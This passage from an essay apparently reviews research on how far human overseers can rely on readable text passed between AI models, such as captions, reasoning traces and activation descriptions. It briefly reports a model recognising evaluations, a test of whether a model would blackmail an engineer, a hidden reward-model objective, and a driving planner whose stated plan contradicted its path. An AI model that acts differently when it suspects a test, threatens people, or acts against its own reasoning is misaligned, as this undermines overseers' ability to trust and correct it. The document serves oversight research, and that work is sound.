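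That is at least a fourfold improvement, although the auditors with NLAs still failed in more than five out of six attempts. The choice of layer also mattered, because NLAs that read a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the reward model that explained them. Earlier research had shown which layer to read in the game, but an auditor of a new model might not have that help.

Claims about what a model believes are the hardest to check. Anthropic reports signs that Opus 4.6 recognized a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted the model as aware of a test in a transcript if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a description that referred to an evaluation. The share of transcripts that met this standard rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being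 tested, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the test questions more realistic.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the descriptions tracked something, but they do not accept that it was a belief. An activation that reflected only how artificial a prompt looked would behave the same way. They add that the advice to confirm findings by other methods fails where overseers need it most, because there is no independent record of a model's hidden goal. This is slightly overstated, since overseers can test for a goal's consequences, but those tests may be much harder than finding a faulty set of training data.

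If the descriptions don't mention a thought, that is also only weak evidence that the model didn't have it. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test. The NLA flagged fewer of these transcripts than simply reading the model's own words did, and even the descriptions of tokens right beside the stated suspicion didn't mention it. Each description also takes about 500 tokens to write, so it is practical to sample only part of a long transcript.

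To check a claim about what an activation does, Šekrst and Geld propose that the auditor edit the claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score never supported the claim, and the auditor should mark the claim as unverified. If it does, the auditor can steer the target model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the couplet experiment, and see whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Success would be evidence for the claim, but failure would be hard to interpret, because the couplet edit worked only about half the time even though the model did go on to write "rabbit".

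## Whether people who can read a model catch its mistakes

The faults described so far were in the text or in its connection to the action, but an overseer can also make mistakes with a text that has none of these faults. People can misread what a text shows, fail to notice what it leaves out, or look less carefully at the case itself because they have an account of it to read. Researchers have tested all three, mostly with systems simpler than robots and cars.

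### Reading about the model instead of looking at the case

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked members of the public to estimate apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Everyone saw the same apartments, with the same eight facts and predicted price for each. Some people were also shown the fixed amounts (a clear model), while others were not (an opaque model). The model used either two of the facts (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or all eight.

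The clear model with two features was about as readable as a model can be. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the terms used for the delivery robot, its display was legible, complete for the decision and faithful, because it showed the whole calculation.

For each of 12 apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual because they had only one bedroom each but two and three bathrooms, respectively. The model overpriced both because it gave every bathroom full value regardless of the number of bedrooms. The two extra bathrooms in the three-bathroom apartment added $700,000 to its predicted price.

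People who saw the clear model with two features were best at guessing their model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than others followed the opaque model with eight features. They would have been more accurate if they had copied its predictions. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people with a clear model stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people with an opaque one. The table shows how this last result held up across the four experiments.

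| Experiment | People | What was new | Did people with a clear model correct the large mistake less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they heard of the model | Practically no difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's prediction; half the people got a warning about odd apartments | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

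The third experiment was meant to measure how far people move towards a model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

A value of 1 means the person adopted the model's prediction, and 0.5 means they settled halfway between that prediction and their own. The values were about the same for the clear model with two features and the opaque one with eight. Surprisingly, people with a clear model corrected the large mistakes as well as everyone else did this time.

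Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had two possible explanations for the difference between the first two experiments and the third. People who first price an apartment themselves may notice its strange layout before the model's numbers distract them. Or the results may differ because of what people saw on the screen while making their final estimate. In the first two experiments, they saw their guess of the model's prediction, and those with the clear model had guessed its inflated price more accurately. In the third, they saw their own first estimate.

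The fourth experiment removed the guess, and people with a clear model still corrected it less, so the guess can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved their estimates, and the disadvantage of the clear model more or less disappeared. This fits the idea that the model's details had drawn attention away from the apartment. The result isn't conclusive, because the message named what the model mishandled and would probably have helped regardless of why people had overlooked it.

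These experiments support the worry that people check a case less when they can read about the model. Extra trust doesn't seem to be the cause. People shown the clear two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in it in the first experiment but not in the second, and they didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments in either experiment.

The effect isn't general, however. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked people to find which of a maze's four exits was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw a highlighted path to that exit, and the path went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured *overreliance*, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

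The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, which were 50 squares by 50. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves, and that an explanation helps when it makes checking much easier. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

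The result most relevant to interface text comes from people who were given the path in words, such as "left, up, right". This contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace it through the maze to see whether it hit a wall. They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation. A good caption is easier to follow than a list of turns, so this may be an unusually hard case.

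### Misreading what is shown

Professionals can misread a display too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each had one of two widely used tools that chart how much features such as age or education contribute to the predictions. The researchers planted six common problems in the exercise. For one, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which put a spike in the age chart.

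Four of the 11 participants showed some suspicion about the spike. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said that age 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence on income and, though unsure why, concluded that it made sense.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw the normal charts, and others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least influential features appeared to be the most influential. The nonsensical charts lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but people who saw them were no more likely to voice a suspicion and rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. About two-thirds of all participants rated it favourably for deployment.

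The study is better known through an MIT Technology Review article, *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020). According to the article, the tools gave people false confidence and made them keener to deploy the models, even when the charts made no sense. The paper supports only part of this. It shows that trained people misread charts and explain away what looks odd in them. But every participant saw charts of some kind, so it can't show that people would have been more cautious without them. The bias towards deployment was also less common among more experienced data scientists.

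A reader may understand every sentence of a model's written reasoning and still be wrong about which ones mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this on 80 university graduates in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had solved simple maths problems and written out their reasoning. The researchers deleted sentences one at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence to see whether its meaning changed. Participants then saw the later sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick the only one whose deletion had changed the later sentence's meaning. As a hint, they also saw how the changed version began.

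Participants picked the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than 48%. Taking longer didn't help, and neither did a scientific background. At least half the participants agreed on an answer for 25 of the 50 questions, but that answer was right on only 40% of those questions, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives 42%).

One of the problems concerned a man who runs 60-metre sprints. The model wrote, "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would naturally trace this to an earlier sentence that stated the distance, but deleting that sentence changed nothing. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began to plan what to work out first. The model could still see the distance in the question, so this was probably another case of a side input making part of the text unnecessary.

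The same example limits what the result means for oversight. Deleting "let me break this down" changed what the model wrote next, but it probably wouldn't have changed the answer to such an easy problem. Participants were bad at tracing how one sentence influenced another. They might have done better at picking the facts the final answer depended on, which is closer to what an overseer wants to know. They were also right more often for DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than for Qwen-3 (20.9%).

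### Not noticing what is missing

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested something close to this problem in a small exploratory study with 31 new people, all on the hardest mazes. For 16, the highlighted path stopped where the AI's route went through a wall. For the other 15, the path continued to the suggested exit, but the part after the wall was blue. They compared both groups with 255 people from their earlier studies.

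People who saw the blue path accepted none of the wrong suggestions, while those whose path stopped accepted some. They did better than people with a written path or no explanation, but not clearly better than people with the ordinary highlighted path. The zero acceptance rate is encouraging but imprecise, because there were so few participants and the comparison groups were recruited earlier.

This comparison is the closest match in the maze and price experiments to a text that omits the decisive fact. The AI had made the same kind of mistake in both versions, but one version marked it and the other left people to notice that something was missing. Even so, the mistake was easier to catch than it would be in most captions, because people could see the maze and that the path ended before the exit. Nothing in the caption "Nobody is in the aisle" suggests that the captioner skipped the floor.

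*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match because it included written reasoning with a step removed. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short description of a situation, a vision-language model's reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or had one flaw that the researchers had introduced: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants judged whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

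| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

When the reasoning was sound, 15.5% of people still reported an error. A missing step raised that rate by only about 24 percentage points, while contradictions and inventions raised it by more than 50. People who missed a flaw of any kind agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. People were about twice as likely to miss the flaw and give a high rating for agreement or trust when it was a missing step (27.5%) as when it was a contradiction (14.5%) or an invention (13.0%).

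Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have noticed a gap without calling it an error, or thought the missing step too obvious to state. The true rate of noticing could therefore be higher than 39.4%. But the question also prompted everybody to think about errors, which an ordinary log would not do. Even allowing for both, the difference between omissions and the other flaws is large. This is the most direct evidence for any of the three ways a reader can go wrong, because the people, the task and the question were alike and only the flaw differed.

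Confident wording seemed to make people miss more errors. The share of people who reported an error was 50.4% with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These averages are too low to cover only the flawed texts, so they evidently include texts without errors, and part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

Automated overseers also miss omissions more often than contradictions. Park and colleagues gave the pictures and texts to six VLMs, which found 70–94% of the contradictions but only 30–68% of the omissions. The detection rate for omissions rose from 31% with a general question to 79% with a prompt that described the types of error, with false alarms on 20% of the sound texts in both cases. A prompt aimed at omissions raised the rate to 90%, but false alarms rose to half the sound texts. The researchers didn't test whether people also do better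 when told to look for omissions.

All the participants in that study could compare the reasoning with the picture, which overseers often can't do. In *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), participants couldn't see the picture and had to decide from a VLM's explanation whether its answer was right. In the paper's main example, the VLM was asked what time of day a photograph showed and answered "noon", when the right answer was "afternoon". Its explanation mentioned a clock on a building, the light and the shadows, but not the time on the clock.

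To help readers, He and colleagues computed two scores. *Visual fidelity* is the share of the explanation's claims about the picture that another model confirms by looking at it. *Contrastiveness* measures whether the explanation rules out the other possible answers:

contrastiveness = support for the given answer / total support for all the possible answers

Support here is the probability, estimated by a language model, that the answer follows from the explanation after any mention of the answers is masked. The clock explanation's support was 0.98 for "noon" but also 0.72 for "afternoon", so its contrastiveness was only 0.57. Low contrastiveness suggests that a decisive detail is missing. An overseer can compute it without the picture but needs a list of the other answers, which the overseer of a robot won't always have.

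When people saw the two scores multiplied together, they judged the VLM's answers correctly 11.1 percentage points more often, and they believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often. So with explanations alone, people had believed many wrong answers that they could have doubted. But the combined score covers both invented and missing details, so we can't tell from the gain how much harm the omissions did. In most tests of these scores, the VLM gave its answer first and explained it afterwards, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer.

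### No test of text passed between two models

No published experiment appears to measure how well overseers judge a system from text that one model passes to another. The closest is the study by He and colleagues, because its readers saw the text but not the picture. However, the readers were asked to judge whether an answer was right, not why a system gave it, and no second model worked from the text.

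That difference matters because an overseer of two models can make more mistakes. The caption may omit the spill, as in the shop aisle, and the overseer also has to judge what the downstream model did with the caption and whether it used a camera as well. There is little evidence even on how often people read such text. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine people chosen for their experience with reasoning models, and eight said they reviewed the written reasoning sometimes or often. Most users have less experience and probably read less of it.

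An experiment on the delivery robot could fill the gap. All participants would see the robot's actions, but only some would also see its captions. The captions would sometimes omit the fact that determined what the robot should do, and some robots would have a camera as a side input. If participants with captions caught fewer bad actions than those without, reading the captions would have made them worse at overseeing the robot.

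## What an overseer can and cannot conclude from reading the text

An overseer who assumes that a model's readable reasoning explains its actions will misjudge most of the systems in this table. The assumption is easy to make. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes the reasoning of NVIDIA's driving model as something people can understand and as "correctly reflected in the trajectory generation afterwards". The paper is about making the model run faster, so it has no reason to test this.

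| System | What a person could read | What was missing or wrong | Did the text drive the result? | What revealed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model working from captions | A description of the picture | Details, such as whether a canopy was open | Yes, but the model also filled gaps from the question and general knowledge | Asking the same questions with the picture and with the caption |
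| Robot arm (Wu and colleagues) | The next step, such as picking up the soup | The plans for familiar tasks were right, but some movements didn't carry them out | Not reliably | Comparing the result of the movement with the plan |
| Driving model (Song and colleagues) | An analysis of the scene and a decision | The influence of the car's speed and recent motion | Hardly, if at all | Swapping the decision and falsifying the car's data |
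| Driving model rewarded for agreement (Foutter and colleagues) | A scene description, a justification and manoeuvre labels | Contradictions in nearly four outputs in ten, and hazards that affected only the path | Unknown without a swap test | Comparing the text with the image and the path, and painting in hazards |
| Concept bottleneck model | Scores for named concepts | Information that the names don't account for | Yes, but partly through that hidden information | Testing on images where the true concepts couldn't help |
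| Descriptions of activations | An English account of a vector inside a model | Many false claims | No, by design | Checking the claims against the text that the model had read |

To find these faults, researchers needed the picture, the movement, another input or the original document as well as the text. The faults also need different remedies. A fuller caption would give the text-only model more to work with, but better text alone wouldn't have fixed the driving model that Song and colleagues tested. Given a false history, that model could argue correctly for a left turn and then plan a right turn.

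### What each layout permits

An overseer can conclude the most from the text-only layout. Once someone has checked that no picture, sensor reading or revealing question reaches the downstream model by another route, the overseer knows that the caption contains everything the model received about the scene, and can use it to rule out reasons for what the model did. For example, if the caption doesn't mention anybody's coat, the robot didn't stop because of the coat's colour, unless the captioner's wording varied with the colour.

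An overseer who reads the caption knows what information the robot had, but not whether it was enough, because the caption doesn't show what the captioner left out or what the downstream model assumed instead.

If a model receives another input besides the text, an overseer cannot tell from the text alone what caused the model's behavior. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports an experiment with a robot policy, a model that chooses a robot's movements, which received camera images and a written instruction. The researchers replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible in the same scene. Where the instruction was the only clue to the task, the robot completed the new task 97% of the time. Where the layout of the objects had always been paired with one task in training, the robot completed the new task at most 1% of the time and nearly always did the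 old one. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene showed the same difference.

The instructions were equally clear in both kinds of scene, so nobody could have predicted the difference by reading them. A second policy, π0.5, behaved differently from the first in the scenes with a telling layout, completing the new task in 28% of attempts, the old one in 30%, and neither in 42%. People wrote these instructions, but a plan that a robot writes for itself can become redundant in the same way.

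A side input doesn't always outweigh the text, either. In another experiment from the same paper, six VLMs estimated a marker's position on a ruled line from a picture and a sentence that gave a range. Depending on the model, 39–78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range. An overseer of a side-input layout can't assume that the text has no effect or that it determines the output.

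When the text describes a model from outside, as a description of an activation does, each claim needs its own check. An overseer can compare a claim about what the model read with the original text, and a claim about what it will write next with the output. Testing a claim that an activation makes the model behave in some way requires an experiment that changes the activation. There may be no way to check a claim about what the model believes. One true claim doesn't establish that the next is true, and long descriptions are risky even when most of their claims are right. If each of ten claims independently had a 90% chance of being true, all ten would be true only 35% of the time.

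### How much reassurance silence gives

Most captions that an overseer reads will mention no hazard. How reassuring that is depends on how often the captioner mentions hazards that are there. Let p be the share of scenes that are hazardous, s the share of hazardous scenes in which the caption mentions the hazard, and f the share of safe scenes in which the caption wrongly mentions one. By Bayes' rule, the risk that remains after a silent caption is

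p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 5% of scenes are hazardous and captions wrongly mention a hazard in 2% of safe scenes. The table compares a good captioner with a poor one over 10,000 scenes.

| | Captions mention 80% of hazards | Captions mention 10% of hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard present and mentioned | 400 | 50 |
| Hazard present but not mentioned | 100 | 450 |
| No hazard, but the caption mentions one | 190 | 190 |
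| No hazard and none mentioned | 9,310 | 9,310 |
| All silent captions | 9,410 | 9,760 |
| Share of silent captions with a hazard | 1.1% | 4.6% |

When the captions mention no hazard, the risk falls from 5% to about 1.1% if the captioner catches 80% of hazards, but only to about 4.6% if it catches 10%. In the second case the overseer has learned almost nothing, and an overseer who wrongly assumes the 80% rate understates the risk about fourfold.

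A caption that mentions no hazard reads the same whether the captioner is good or poor. Across the whole log, though, the good captioner mentions a hazard in 5.9% of scenes and the poor one in 2.4%. An overseer who knew the true rates of hazards and false alarms could work out from the log's percentage how many hazards the captions missed. But someone has to look at the scenes to get those true rates, and it is simpler to check scenes whose captions mention no hazard. In a random sample of 300 such scenes, a checker would expect to find about 3 hazards with the good captioner and about 14 with the poor one.

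The average miss rate can also hide a kind of hazard that the captioner never reports. Suppose that 400 of the 500 hazardous scenes have a person in the way and 100 have a spill, and that the captioner mentions every person and no spills. It still catches 80% of hazards, and a caption that mentions no hazard still leaves a 1.1% risk, but all of that risk is from spills. The chance of a spill was 1% before the overseer read the caption, so a caption that mentions no hazard does not reduce it. Real captioners may well have such gaps, since Yang and colleagues found that captions conveyed activities much better than the state of objects. An overseer should therefore measure the miss rate separately for each kind of hazard that matters.

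The arithmetic above gives the risk that the scene contains a hazard, which doesn't set even a rough limit on the risk that the robot acts badly. A caption-only robot that drives on whenever the caption mentions no hazard will drive into every hazard the caption missed, and it may also mishandle some that the caption mentioned. A robot with a camera might do better or worse. Suppose the good captioner mentions no hazard, and the robot avoids 90% of the unmentioned hazards but swerves dangerously in 3% of safe scenes because of something else in the image. It would then act badly after about 3.1% of such captions, nearly three times the scene risk. Without the swerving, the figure would be about 0.1%.

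### Matching the test to the conclusion

Different conclusions need different evidence, and none of these tests can do the work of the others.

| What the overseer wants to conclude | Test | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The text covers what matters in the scene | Compare the text with the raw input, including when the text mentions nothing | That the downstream model used the text, or that coverage is as good in rare scenes |
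| The decision depends on the text | Swap the text and keep all other inputs the same | That the text is accurate, or that nothing else matters too |
| The decision doesn't depend on some side input | Remove or alter that input | That the text fills the gap, or that other side inputs have no effect |
| The information is in the meaning and not the phrasing | Reword the text and keep its meaning | That the text is true, or that the words have no private meaning that survives rewording |
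| The action does what the text describes | Check the outcome, in a simulator or afterwards | That the text caused the action, or that the next action will match |

Each test can also mislead if the tester runs it carelessly.

Editing the input can help an overseer compare an explanation with the scene. When Manalu and colleagues erased objects that driving models had named, the new explanations dropped them. The software also had to remove shadows and reflections, and the researchers discarded images where traces remained, such as the glare of an erased car's tail lights. The result is good evidence that the explanations tracked the objects they named, but not that they named everything the model's path depended on. To test that, somebody could erase things the explanation leaves out. If the path changes and the explanation doesn't, the explanation is not complete for the decision.

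The result of a swap test depends on the kind of edit, so testing only one kind isn't enough. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning moved its path only half a centimetre more than a harmless rewording did, and a tester who stopped there would have concluded that the text had no influence. But inserting a decision from another scene moved the path 48 centimetres more than a rewording, and negating the decision moved it 60 centimetres more. In the earlier Alpamayo-R1, rewriting the decision to be wrong had an effect of 48 centimetres, but inserting another scene's decision had an effect of only 7. Perhaps the model gives less weight to a decision whose reasons don't fit the scene.

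Overseers can't run the test on some systems. Manalu and colleagues had to leave out three driving models. One didn't pass its written reasoning to the planner, another produced a fixed template instead of a decision about the scene, and the third mixed its reasoning with the coordinates, so nobody could change one without disturbing the other. A builder who wants overseers to be able to test the text should put the decision in its own sentence, which the next stage receives and a person can replace.

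It helps to vary the size of the change when testing side inputs. Song and colleagues divided the shift in the path by the distance the false sideways speed alone would have carried the car. When the false speed was 2% of the car's forward speed, the ratio was 1.00, about what one would expect if the planner simply treated the reading as correct. The ratio rose to 1.47 at 6% and 2.17 at 10%, an overreaction that a single small test would have missed.

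An overseer can also learn more by altering several inputs in turn. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene lowered the same family's driving score from 92.56 to 92.36, about as little as swapping the written decision did. This suggests that the driving depends mainly on the car's own data, and the false-speed test supports that. The score is too coarse to rule out smaller effects.

Outcome checks are the most direct protection against a bad action. In one scene with a painted-in hazard, a planner that Foutter and colleagues had trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist, but produced a path that sped up. Comparing the path with the text would catch this immediately.

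Any of these results may also not hold in other scenes. One robot policy followed its instructions when they were the only clue to the task but ignored them in other scenes. A tester who tried new instructions only in the first kind of scene would have approved it. Tests need to include the kinds of scene in which the overseer plans to rely on the text, especially unusual ones.

### Keeping the words or moving to vectors

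Because text loses so much information and can mislead its readers, a builder might reasonably consider replacing it with a continuous adapter between the models.

The strongest argument for vectors is that they lose less information than text. Yang and colleagues' reader lost 9 to 16 points of accuracy when it relied on captions from strong models. In a robot or a car, the missing detail could be a wet floor or a child at the kerb. *Beyond tokens*, the 2026 survey of agents that exchange vectors, adds that choosing a word discards the alternatives and the model's degree of confidence.

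The survey's headline comparison overstates the gap between what text and vectors can carry. It compares the 15 to 17 bits that one token can carry with the more than 40,000 bits that one vector has room for. But a caption has hundreds of tokens, and a vector's capacity doesn't show how much information about the scene it holds. The survey acknowledges both points, and warns that sending more information can even harm the receiving model if the two models' vectors don't match well. Among the eighteen methods it reviews, one reports an average gain of 0.38% on familiar benchmarks, and another reports gains of up to 27%. These figures come from different models and comparisons, so they don't show what a given builder would gain.

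Speed isn't guaranteed either. The survey gives a condition for vectors to save time:

time saved on writing and reading text > set-up time + payload size / bandwidth + time to align the vectors + time to insert them

If the payload is two gigabytes and the connection moves one gigabyte a second, the vectors are worth sending only if they save more than two seconds. That is plausible for long shared documents, but much less so for a one-line caption.

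Another argument for vectors is that nobody mistakes them for an explanation. An overseer of the 10,000 scenes who saw only vectors would keep the original risk estimate of 5%, while one who trusted the poor captions would be worse off, believing the risk was 1.1%. But an overseer who had measured the poor captioner's error rate would correctly put the risk at 4.6%, which is slightly better than 5%, and one who had measured the good captioner's would gain a lot. So this is mainly an argument for measuring captioners. It still has some force as an argument for vectors, because knowing the error rate won't necessarily make people look harder at each case, and in some of the apartment-price experiments people who could see how a model worked corrected its large mistakes less.

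Vectors are obviously unreadable, so they don't give overseers false assurance, but this advantage may not last. Overseers will want to know what the vectors contain, and a tool that translates them into English brings back the problem of fluent descriptions that contain false claims.

Text has practical advantages over vectors. A person can log it, search it a year later, compare it with the picture and correct a mistake by typing. One set of vectors can be swapped for another, but changing the floor from "dry" to "wet" requires a tool that finds where the vectors represent the floor. Even the people who build a vector channel may not know what it contributes. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites an audit that separated the effect of receiving any message at all from the effect of the message's particular content. On one benchmark, one of these helped and the other hurt,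 and both effects reversed with a larger model.

That paper proposes that models use language when dealing with people but not be required to use it internally. Part of its argument draws on evidence about humans. People transmit about 39 bits a second in speech, whatever the language, but a machine has no need to keep to a human listener's pace. People who have lost most of their language to brain damage can still do arithmetic and reason about other minds, which suggests that language is more a means of communication than the medium of thought. The paper acknowledges that models are harder to audit without language, and it would let agents communicate with each other in something other than human language only if a person can still audit the exchange.

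This last condition is decisive for interface text, at least for now, because today's vector channels don't meet it. A caption that passes between two models is inside the system from a user's point of view, but for an overseer it is often the only readable evidence of what the second model received. The comparison with the brain is also weaker support for oversight than for engineering. The paper notes that people give reasons for their choices that didn't cause those choices, which is a reason not to check a system only through what it reports at its boundary.

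*Beyond tokens* proposes a compromise for systems that need strict auditing. One model sends another a short readable statement, which the survey calls a visible commitment, together with vectors that carry the detail. The survey insists that designers build auditing into the exchange from the start instead of adding a viewing tool later. It asks for two kinds of link between the words and the vectors:

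- A *cryptographic* link attaches a digital fingerprint of the vectors to the statement, so that anyone can detect a later change. The survey cites evidence that checks of the text alone can miss tampering with the vectors, and that fingerprints caught the changes the researchers recorded.
- A *semantic* link means that the vectors and the words agree in content. The survey doesn't give a method for establishing this, and lists it among the things that future benchmarks should measure.

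The hybrid's serious problem is that nothing links the meaning of the text to the meaning of the vectors, which the receiving model gets as a side input. The text might say "Nobody is in the aisle" while the vectors also carry information about a wet floor, the colour of somebody's coat and a mistaken report of a ladder. The fingerprint proves that the first model sent these vectors but not what they mean, and the survey concedes that a legitimate sender can pass on harmful content with a valid fingerprint. To learn whether the robot follows the words or the vectors, an overseer would have to swap each in turn while keeping the other fixed. The hybrid is still better than an undeclared side input, because the log shows that a second channel exists and preserves its contents for testing.

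The best design probably depends on which error would do the most harm. If a shop's system picks out customers for bag checks, the main danger is a decision made for a bad reason, such as skin colour. A text bottleneck with standard wording and a searchable log justifies losing a good deal of accuracy there, although a description of clothing could still act as a proxy for skin colour. If the system drives a car, the main danger is a missed detail, and it would be reckless to withhold camera images from the system to make the log easier to interpret. The car's builder should let the system use the images, save them with the text, and check the planned path directly before the car follows it.
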